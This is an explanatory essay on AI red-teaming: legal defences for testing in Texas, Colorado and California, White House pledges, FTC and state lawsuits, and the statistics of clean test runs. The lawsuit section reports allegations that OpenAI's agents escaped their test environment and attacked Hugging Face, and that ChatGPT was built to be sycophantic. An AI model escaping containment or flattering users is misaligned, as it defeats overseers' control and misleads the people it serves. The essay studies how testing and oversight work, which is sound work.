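Texas protects some companies that test their AI models, though it does not require testing. Its AI act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. The second prohibition is the act's version of a ban on manipulation. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing".

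A company can also qualify if it discovers the violation through feedback, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. If it relies on an internal review, it must also substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. The act doesn't apply that condition to the other routes, including red-teaming, and it sets no standard for the red-teaming itself.

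As worded, this defence applies when a company finds a violation, so a clean result does not trigger it. That is sensible in one respect, because companies have no reason to run easy tests that find nothing. But the defence does not explicitly require the company to repair what it found. A separate provision already bars the state's attorney general from suing a company that cures a violation within 60 days of receiving notice and documents how it did so. The testing defence therefore matters most to companies that have not done this. Read literally, it could protect a company that found a violation and left it in place, though a court might be reluctant to read it that way.

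The Texas act's focus on intent makes the defence less important than it looks, because red teams mostly find faults that nobody intended. If testers discover that a hiring tool favours men, they have not found a violation of the act unless somebody intended that, and under the act unequal effects alone do not prove intent. In its analysis of the bill, the Texas Legislature raised the concern that AI systems "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias", but the act's ban on discrimination doesn't cover inadvertent bias. Other civil rights laws may still cover it.

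Test records can matter even without the defence, because if a consumer complains, the attorney general can demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and any known limitations. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* describes the act as "something of a middle path" between regulating powerful models and regulating single industries.

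Colorado's 2024 AI act had a more demanding version of the same defence. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, whether or not it was intended. A company could defend itself by showing that it had discovered a violation through adversarial testing or red-teaming, had cured it, and had complied with NIST's risk management framework or an equivalent.

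That defence never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the 2024 act. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law covers only automated tools used in "consequential decisions" about people and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

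The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon adds in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* that the new law also removes the affirmative defences, but considers this less significant than it appears because, without the duty of care, companies have less to defend against. Existing anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a company sued under one of them may still want to show its test results, but it can't rely on a fixed rule about how much weight those results carry.

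California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decisions about jobs. Under these rules, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim or the defence against it. A court can consider the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and how the employer responded to them.

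Suppose an employer tested a CV-ranking tool two years ago, using 50 pairs of applicants with different names. The test showed that the tool ranked women slightly lower, but the employer did nothing about it, and the supplier has since replaced the underlying model. In Texas, the employer might try to argue that it discovered the problem through testing. In California, the test could hurt the employer's case more than help it, because the test was small and old and the employer ignored the result. Even a better test would not automatically protect the employer, because the rules treat testing as evidence to be weighed.

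Neither the California rules nor the two state acts require a company to publish its test results. New York City does require employers to publish a summary of yearly bias audits for certain hiring tools. Companies that advertise their test results are also subject to the law on misleading marketing.

### A promise: the White House pledges

The US government first sought red-teaming through voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House to carry out internal and external red-teaming of their models, covering areas such as bias, discrimination, and biological and cyber risks. They also promised to publish reports on major new models, including the results of adversarial testing.

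In the same document, they acknowledged that AI systems may "continue to have weaknesses and vulnerabilities even after robust red-teaming", so they promised to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws after release, for example by paying rewards. A company that now presents red-teaming as proof that a model is safe claims more than the leading developers did in 2023.

A second set of promises followed on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies agreed to put in place "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to examine the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have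 signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The controls are supposed to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and to keep models from hacking into other systems. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

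External auditors would help if they had enough access and published their findings. But an auditor who confirms that a company's controls work as described may learn little about how often the model gives biased answers, depending on what the controls measure. Reports of the accord do not mention targets for bias, manipulation or privacy. Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the companies already take some of its steps or had promised them before. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told them he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

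### What each rule asks a company to show

A company that says its testing "meets legal requirements" could mean very different things depending on the rule:

| Rule | Must a test take place? | Must the company document it? | Must it reach a score? | Must it repair faults? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Yes, for the AI Office | No | It must reduce systemic risks |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Yes, to show compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes, when monitoring finds them in a running service |
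| Texas AI act | No, but testing can support a defence | Only as needed to prove the defence | No | Not stated in the defence; a cure within 60 days prevents a lawsuit |
| Colorado's 2024 act (replaced) | No, but testing could support a defence | Enough to prove the defence | No | Yes, to use the defence |
| California employment rules | No, but a lack of testing can count against an employer | Only as needed for evidence | No, but results matter | No fixed duty, but the response matters |
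| 2023 White House commitments | Promised | Promised, in public reports | No | No specific promise |
| 2026 White House accord | Promised, as internal controls and outside audits | Promised, as reports to the board | None reported | None reported |

Only the Chinese standard sets a passing score, and a company can reach it while failing badly on one kind of discrimination. The other rules mostly concern what a company did. Regulators may have good reasons to ask about that, but customers who want to know how a model behaves need different information.

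### Due care and a safe model

A company shows due care by making a reasonable effort to look for foreseeable harms and acting on what it finds. Safety depends on how the model behaves in use. Due care makes a model more likely to be safe, but a model can be unsafe despite due care or safe without it.

Two hypothetical companies sell tools for ranking job applicants. The first tests thousands of pairs of CVs, hires outside red-teamers, fixes the faults they find and tests again. Its tool still marks down people who attended schools that teach in a particular minority language, because no tester thought to check for that. The second runs no tests, and its tool happens to treat applicants equally. A court judging which company had been careful should favour the first, but an applicant from one of those schools would be better off with the second company's tool.

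Courts and regulators also judge a company's care against what was possible or usual at the time. Article 55, for example, refers to the state of the art. If the best available tests are poor, a company can use them carefully and still know little about its model. A company that relied on a model grader before *A Coin Flip for Safety* exposed the weakness of such graders might have acted reasonably, but its failure counts would have been unreliable.

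There is still a good case for laws that reward the process of testing. Without some protection, a thorough red-team report could become the most damaging document in a lawsuit against the company that commissioned it. Lawyers would have reason to advise against thorough testing, and a company that found nothing would be in a stronger legal position than one that found and repaired 40 faults. The Texas and Colorado defences both address this problem.

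Lawmakers would also find it hard to demand a safe outcome instead. People can type anything into a chatbot, so no developer can promise that it will never give a biased answer. A rule that punished every failure equally would treat a developer that spent months reducing the failure rate the same as one that made no effort. Lawmakers could set a maximum failure rate, as China has done, but they would then have to choose the questions and the grader or let companies choose them. Developers would also find a fixed set of questions easier to prepare for over time, whereas a duty to use the best current methods becomes stricter as the methods improve.

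Records of even weak tests are useful because they let outsiders check later whether a company acted on warnings. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before their company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If the law had required a formal record of such warnings and the response to them, regulators could have asked for it without waiting for a leak.

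The main objection is that companies will do the cheapest testing that earns the protection. Feffer and colleagues' warning about "security theater" matters more if a brief exercise can also give a company a legal defence. This is a serious problem for a defence like Texas's, which sets no standard for the quality of the testing. It was less serious under Colorado's 2024 act, which also required a company to cure the violation and follow a recognised framework.

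California's approach deals with the objection best, because a court can give little weight to a careless test and count an ignored result against the employer. But an employer can't know in advance how much testing will be enough, and small employers that buy their tools from others may struggle to get the test results they need.

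## What do companies tell customers, and what if the claim is wrong?

A company that buys an AI tool rarely sees the seller's raw test records. It has to judge the product from documents that the seller writes or pays for, and many of these contain no test results:

| Document | Result, process or assurance? | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Results, with some description of the process | Scores on tests that the developer chose, sometimes with outside testers' findings |
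| Trust page (a web page about security and compliance) | Assurance | General statements and a list of certificates |
| Answers to a security questionnaire | Process | The seller's own account of what it does, often as yes or no |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Process | An auditor's confirmation that the company has a system for managing AI |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Process and result | An auditor's confirmation of safeguards, backed by outside tests of an AI agent |
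| Contract | Assurance with legal force | Promises about the product, and limits on what the seller owes if it fails |

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an auditor checks, for example, that it has a procedure for assessing risks and that staff follow it. A certified company could still sell a model that gives women worse career advice, because the standard sets no limit on how often a model may fail.

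AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product, because it requires outside tests of the AI agent at least every three months. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents, introduced it in 2025. An insurer has reason to want tests that predict real failures, because it pays for those failures, but it also gains from certifying more customers. A buyer should ask for the test report as well as the certificate, to see how many attempts the testers made and how often the agent failed.

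Questionnaires are weaker evidence, because a seller can truthfully answer "yes" to "Do you red-team your models for bias?" after a single afternoon's work. Contracts often don't help either, because sellers typically disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of a model's outputs. A buyer with enough bargaining power can ask for a specific promise. For example, the seller of a hiring tool could promise that changing only the name on a CV will alter its ranking in no more than 2% of an agreed set of CV pairs.

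### Reading a system card

System cards are usually the most informative of these documents, but a buyer has to check what each figure measures. In xAI's paired test for sycophancy, for example, Grok 4.20 did better than Grok 4 by only one percentage point. With 500 pairs, chance alone could easily produce a gap several times as large, so the result doesn't show an improvement. The test also doesn't measure whether the model treats people differently because of their names or dialects, which is the bias that would most worry an employer.

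The Grok 4.20 card's entry for manipulation is the codeword game. A high score might be a warning sign, but a shop couldn't tell from a low score whether the model would pressure its customers into buying something.

Neither test involves personal data. A buyer concerned about privacy would want to know whether the developer tried to extract training data from the model, and how many times. The buyer would also want to know whether the model could reveal one customer's information to another. That depends largely on how the buyer's own product stores and retrieves data, so the buyer cannot determine it from a developer's system card alone.

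### The US government as a customer

The US federal government is a large enough customer to demand more. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, telling agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty. Under the neutrality principle, developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers.

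In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to request, at a minimum, a vendor's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including bias test results. Under the order, a vendor that breaks these contract terms and fails to correct the problem may also have to pay for removing its model.

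The government did not set a maximum level of political bias or prescribe a test, so vendors can choose tests on which their models do well. Political bias is also only one kind of bias. A benefits agency could buy a model with an excellent score for political neutrality and later find that it gives worse advice to people who write in Spanish.

### How a developer's test reaches a deployer

Companies often leave out the test conditions when they repeat another company's results. Suppose a developer reports that its model treated 97% of paired CVs equally in a test run in English with no system prompt. A software company builds a hiring tool on the model and writes on its trust page that "the underlying model is tested for bias". An employer buys the tool and tells applicants that its software is fair. The employer has relied on the software company, which relied on the developer, but nobody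 has tested the tool that ranks the applicants.

The developer's test can't replace the missing one, because the developer did not have the software company's instructions, the employer's job descriptions or its applicants. An instruction such as "prefer candidates who will fit our culture" could introduce a bias that never appeared in the developer's results.

Deployers also change the models they buy. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes tests the law firm's lawyers ran on clients' AI tools, including a shopping assistant and chatbots for patients and physicians. Companies tended to rely on the original model's guardrails (its filters and built-in limits) without checking whether their own modifications had affected those guardrails. Some of the modifications let users get answers that the original model would probably have blocked.

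Technical teams often told the lawyers that a change had not affected the guardrails, but tests then showed that the model behaved differently. Even replacing the component that summarises text could weaken the filtering of harmful content. The paper advertises a service and gives no failure rates, so it can't show how common these problems are. They are still a good reason for deployers to test the finished product, and to retest it after changes that engineers expect to be harmless.

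### When a company can't support its claim

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against companies that deceive consumers. Its long-standing advertising policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If the company says that tests support the claim, it needs at least the evidence that its wording implies. A company that says "we red-team our model" therefore needs little more than a record of red-teaming, but it needs a comparison between versions of the model if it says "red-teaming has made our model less biased".

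The best-known precedent on bias is the FTC's December 2024 case against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software. The company had advertised its software as free of gender and racial bias, and the FTC alleged that it had no adequate evidence for this. IntelliVision had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it used images of only about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. In the settlement, the company agreed not to make claims about the software's accuracy or its performance across groups without competent and reliable testing.

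Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, wrote separately that "bias" can mean several things and that unequal error rates are not necessarily bias. But IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, so he concluded that the company had to be able to support every reasonable one. A company has much less to prove if it claims only that error rates for men and women differed by less than one percentage point in a named test.

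The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 October 2026 it sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are formal orders to produce evidence, Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026). According to her unnamed source, the demands ask for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). They are not accusations, but they would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

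Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred major AI companies from making misleading statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks (Fortune, 2026). Those frameworks cover catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so a false claim about bias would usually fall under ordinary consumer or discrimination law.

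### The states' cases against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI over what it told the public about safety. Their claims are so far only allegations. The main one, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety about products that were harmful, especially to children.

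The states also allege that OpenAI rushed out releases without enough safety testing, even though whistleblowers and others inside the company had warned of the dangers. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026). OpenAI therefore faces complaints both that it tested too little and that its testing was itself dangerous.

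OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the same month, alleging that they broke consumer protection law (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The state's defence for companies that red-team their models is part of its AI act, so it may not help OpenAI in a consumer protection case.

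Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's marketing with ChatGPT's behaviour. It quotes the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and objects that OpenAI's advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. It also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic so that users would have longer conversations.

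Florida cites as evidence of sycophancy a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It also cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who examined the chat logs of a man ChatGPT had convinced he had made a great mathematical discovery. Adler found that the chatbot agreed with the man in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. These figures come from real conversations, an advantage over most company tests. But one man's logs can't show how ChatGPT treats people in general, and "yes" is often the correct answer.

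Florida also alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for only one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The state says OpenAI's catastrophic-risk team later described the process as "squeezed". In a statement that Action News Jax published, OpenAI called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes, and said it works continuously to strengthen its safeguards.

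California sued OpenAI on 16 November over whether it tested its models safely. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

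The complaint's opening allegations concern cybersecurity, not bias or everyday manipulation, but the same legal argument could apply to claims about other tests. For example, a state can challenge a company's factual claim that its bias testing is independent or continuous. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

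### When test records prove knowledge

A company's test records can show that it took care, but also that it knew about a fault. Under Florida's consumer law, for example, a court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which includes cases where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. A company that advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers will find it hard to claim it didn't know otherwise if its own testers had reported a month earlier that the chatbot was unsafe for them.

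In February 2026, the trial in New Mexico's case against Meta revealed the results of the company's internal red-teaming of a chatbot, although the suit focused on Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, state investigators had created a social media profile for a fictional 13-year-old, and adults soon sent it sexual solicitations. The state then sued Meta, accusing it of misleading statements about safety, among other things (Fortune, 2026).

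Meta's chatbot violated the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Meta's June 2025 report gave failure rates of 66.8% for child sexual exploitation, 63.6% for a category that combined sexual crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% for suicide and self-harm. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor, cited these results as an expert witness.

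These results come from tests designed to provoke failures, so they don't show how often a child would have come across such content in ordinary use. Meta had not released the chatbot, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), although the university's headline gives the impression that children were already using it.

Meta answered that red-teaming had raised concerns, so it did not launch the product, and that this is why it tests products. That is a good answer for this product, because the test led to a safer decision. If Meta had released the chatbot unchanged, the same report would have been strong evidence against it. The results can't show whether the chatbots Meta did release were safer.

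Meta's lawyer answered the wider charge of deception by telling the jury that the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). The jury nevertheless found in March that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and imposed penalties of $375 million. A general warning may not be enough to protect a company that has also made reassuring claims. But the verdict covered Meta's platforms as a whole, so we can't tell from it how much weight the jurors gave to the chatbot tests.

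### Testing through lawyers

Companies run some tests through lawyers partly because the results could become damaging evidence. In American law, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. If a lawyer commissions a red-team exercise to advise a company on its legal position, the company may be able to withhold the report from its opponents.

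Lawyers can also spot failures that engineers miss. DLA Piper's lawyers try to make a client's system produce outputs that could break laws such as those on consumer protection or children's privacy. A chatbot that politely and confidently recommends the wrong medicine might pass a filter for offensive content, but a lawyer would recognise the liability.

Privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so a state can still run its own tests of a product. Courts also consider why a report was written when deciding whether privilege covers it. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to hand the report over, finding that the bank would have commissioned a very similar one for business reasons anyway. A company that red-teams every model before release could have to hand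 over its reports for the same reason.

A company usually cannot rely on a privileged report to prove that it took care while keeping the unfavourable parts secret. It could also lose the privilege by showing the report to customers. Privileged testing may make a product safer if it encourages testers to be frank, but it gives customers almost no evidence they can check.

### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

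Customers often can't judge the quality of the tests that companies do publicise, either. Feffer and colleagues base their charge of "security theater" on this problem. The term refers to measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Their 2024 paper compared six exercises, which covered models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as various models at DEF CON.

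Some organisers ran a single round of tests, while others used early results to decide what to examine next. One exercise looked for national security risks, but most had broad aims such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and only one released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts.

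These choices affected what the testers found. Crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to subjects where the model failed easily, so more difficult risks may have gone untested. Experts explored risks in more detail, but their choice of risks depended on who was on the team. When language models did the testing, the classifiers that graded the answers recognised only certain types of offensive reply. Two companies could therefore both truthfully say they had red-teamed their models for harmful behaviour, even though they had looked for almost entirely different faults.

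Red-teaming does find faults and lead to repairs. Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps that OpenAI then tested for at scale, and Meta held back its chatbot. DLA Piper reports that red-teaming has reduced unwanted outputs, but it gives no figures and describes the practice as "risk reduction, not risk elimination".

This reply is correct but doesn't fully answer Feffer and colleagues, who accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively behind closed doors. They object to companies and policymakers using such a loosely defined activity to calm every safety concern. A test can be useful to the engineers who run it and still give customers no reason to believe a particular claim. The six exercises are now several years old, but the disclosure problem remains. The 2026 JobStreet case study, for example, describes its method in detail but gives no scores.

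Feffer and colleagues also wrote a list of questions for people who organise red-teaming, and buyers could ask a seller many of them. Which version did the team test, and with which safeguards? How much risk had the company decided to accept? How much time and what kind of access did the testers have? Who is responsible for fixing problems, and how will the company check that the fixes worked? A seller that has tested its product seriously should be able to answer most of these from its records, even if it withholds details that would help attackers.

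## How much does a clean result prove?

A clean result is a test run in which the testers found no failure. It puts an upper limit on how often the model is likely to fail, but it can't show that the model never fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how low that limit is for tests of different sizes. Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, wants companies to state exactly what a clean result supports, but disagrees with critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless.

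### The chance of a clean run

Suppose a model has a harm rate of *p*, meaning that it gives harmful answers to a share *p* of requests of some kind. The chance that it answers one random request safely is 1 − *p*. If the results are independent, meaning that one gives no clue to another, the chance of two safe answers is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and the chance of a clean run, in which all *n* answers are safe, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

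Kaur's main example is a test with 520 requests, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench. If the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean run is 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 59%. A model that fails once in every thousand requests will therefore pass this test more often than not. The same formula gives the chance of a clean run for other harm rates and test sizes:

| True harm rate | 250 requests | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests |
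|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 0.5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 59% | 12% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 95% | 81% | 37% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Even a test of that size would usually miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 requests, but a popular chatbot would show that fault many times a day.

### From a clean run to an upper limit

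Testers don't know the true harm rate, so they usually calculate the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 0.57% for 520 requests. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 1 in 20 such tests would come out clean. Statisticians call this figure the 95% upper bound.

A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper bound at about 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the equation becomes *np* ≈ 3. For 520 requests, 3/520 gives 0.58%, close to the exact answer.

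A bound of 0.57% allows up to about 5,700 failures in a million similar conversations. The test result is consistent with that many failures or with none. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the company would need to run about 30,000 requests without a failure.

Some reports give a slightly higher bound for the same result. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which splits the allowance for error between a lower and an upper bound. At 95% confidence, a clean result on 520 requests then gives an upper bound of 0.71%.

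After a clean run, the lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer is always zero. Nazeri and colleagues found a way to raise it for a single fixed prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so they search for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The true chance of a harmful answer can't be less than that total. A model can therefore pass many tests on a prompt even when its developer could prove that it will sometimes fail.

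### Low is not the same as reduced

A clean run can support the claim that a model's harm rate is low. To claim that the rate has fallen, a company also needs results for the earlier version, and usually a much larger test.

Suppose the old version fails on 1% of requests and the new one on 0.5%. With 520 requests for each, the old version should fail about five times and the new one two or three times. Chance could easily hide or reverse such a small gap. In Kaur's simulations, a test of this size detected the improvement only 23% of the time.

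The number of requests needed for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two harm rates. The figure 1.645 limits the chance of announcing an improvement that isn't there to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the answer is about 3,700 requests per version. Bigger improvements are easier to detect. A fall from 1% to 0.1% would take only about 830.

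The business software company Salesforce made a claim of this kind in September 2024. *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*, by Cha, Lugo and Tan, describes tests of an AI tool that helps programmers write code. Employees first competed to find faults, and some noticed that the tool might consider gender when it wrote code to predict what customers would buy. Staff then wrote adversarial prompts by hand, looking for toxicity, leaks of sensitive content and bias against protected groups. The company added new guardrails, which it credits with reducing "problematic outputs from adversarial prompts by 90%".

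Demonstrating such a large cut need not take a large test. If 20% of prompts drew a problematic output before the change and 2% afterwards, about 40 prompts per version would usually be enough. But the post gives no counts, and to weigh the figure a reader would need to know several things:

- **How many prompts the team ran, and how many failed each time.** A fall from 10 failures in 100 prompts to 1 in 100 is a 90% cut, but the true cut could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 99%. With 100 times as many prompts and failures, the range would narrow to between 88% and 92%.
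- **Whether the second set of prompts was new.** If the team re-ran only the prompts that had failed, some would pass by luck. A prompt that fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing on the next try without any repair.
- **Who graded the outputs**, by what criteria, and whether the graders knew which version they were grading.
- **How the cut divides between the risks.** Toxic outputs could have almost vanished while biased ones stayed as common as before.
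- **How many failures remain.** A 90% cut leaves a rate of 5% if the tool started at 50%, and 0.1% if it started at 1%.
- **Whether the tool now refuses more harmless requests.**

The post is good evidence that Salesforce looked for bias, found some and acted on it. It is weak evidence of how much the tool improved, and no evidence that the tool is 90% less biased in ordinary use.

### When a clean run outweighs a failure

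Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to show that whether one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run depends on how common the fault is. The ratio is the chance of a result if the model has a higher harm rate, divided by the chance of the same result if it has a lower one. A ratio of 1 means the result doesn't help to choose between the two rates.

If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 requests has a 0.54% chance at the higher rate and a 7.4% chance at the lower one. A clean run therefore favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a 7% probability.

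Now suppose the test turned up exactly one failure. Surprisingly, this also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a model with a harm rate of 1% should have failed about five times. For rarer faults, the result is different:

| Harm rates compared | A clean run of 520 favours | One failure in 520 favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | The lower rate, by 14 to 1 | The lower rate, by 7 to 1 |
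| 0.1% and 0.05% | The lower rate, by 1.3 to 1 | The higher rate, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | The lower rate, by 1.03 to 1 | The higher rate, by 1.9 to 1 |

Suppose a test is meant to distinguish a given failure rate from half that rate. A clean run of *n* requests supports the lower rate as strongly as a run with one failure supports the higher rate when the higher rate is about 0.693/*n*. For 520 requests, that is 0.133%, or 1 in 750. The clean run is stronger evidence than the single failure if the higher rate is above this threshold, and weaker if it is below. When the higher rate is above 0.267%, even a run with one failure supports the lower rate.

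A clean run of moderate size can be good evidence that a model lacks a common fault, such as habitually giving one-sided answers. It is very weak evidence about a rare fault, such as revealing a stranger's medical record once in 100,000 conversations. A reproducible failure shows that the model is capable of the behaviour, but no clean run can show that it isn't.

The strength of evidence a company needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts undecided between two fault rates, one half the other, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should ask for a result at least 100 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. If the higher rate is 1%, 915 requests without a fault would be enough, but the regulator would need about 9,200 at 0.1% and 92,000 at 0.01%. For much rarer faults,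 Kaur argues that companies should stop enlarging their benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

### Why one skilled campaign can be worth thousands of prompts

Fixed prompts are weak evidence about rare faults because each prompt has only a tiny chance of exposing one. Skilled red-teamers can do better by following up on whatever looks promising. Suppose a campaign would find a certain fault in 90% of models that have it and report it in 10% of acceptable models. Finding nothing would then be nine times as likely with an acceptable model (90%) as with a faulty one (10%). Testers would need about 4,400 fixed prompts in a row with no harmful response to get equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

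These are Kaur's illustrative figures, not measurements of real red teams, and the advantage depends on the gap between them. If the campaign would report a fault in 90% of faulty models and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean result favours the acceptable model by only 1.5 to 1. If both figures were 90%, a clean result would not favour either model. A clean result from a red team with a very high success rate can therefore provide little reassurance.

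Fixed tests can also stop distinguishing between models. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test for disallowed content, so the test "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety. The company introduced a harder test and planned to stop publishing the old one.

A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the testers send. An expert who sends 100 prompts chooses each one in light of earlier answers, so a wrong guess at the start can spoil the whole search. Entering *n* = 100 into the formulas would therefore greatly exaggerate the evidence. For a second trial, the company needs different testers who know nothing of the first campaign. Two clean campaigns would favour the acceptable model by 81 to 1 if the two teams don't share blind spots.

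To find out how good its testers are, the company also needs a positive control, a model known to have the fault. For example, engineers could train a hiring tool to mark down graduates of certain schools, then see how many red teams notice. They should also give the teams a model without the fault to learn how often they raise false alarms.

A few such trials give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If 9 out of 10 teams find the planted fault, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 56%. With false alarms still at 10%, a clean campaign would then favour the acceptable model by about 2 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one. Even so, a rough estimate is much better than none, and Kaur notes that developers routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their testers catch the fault.

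### Near-duplicates and repeated answers

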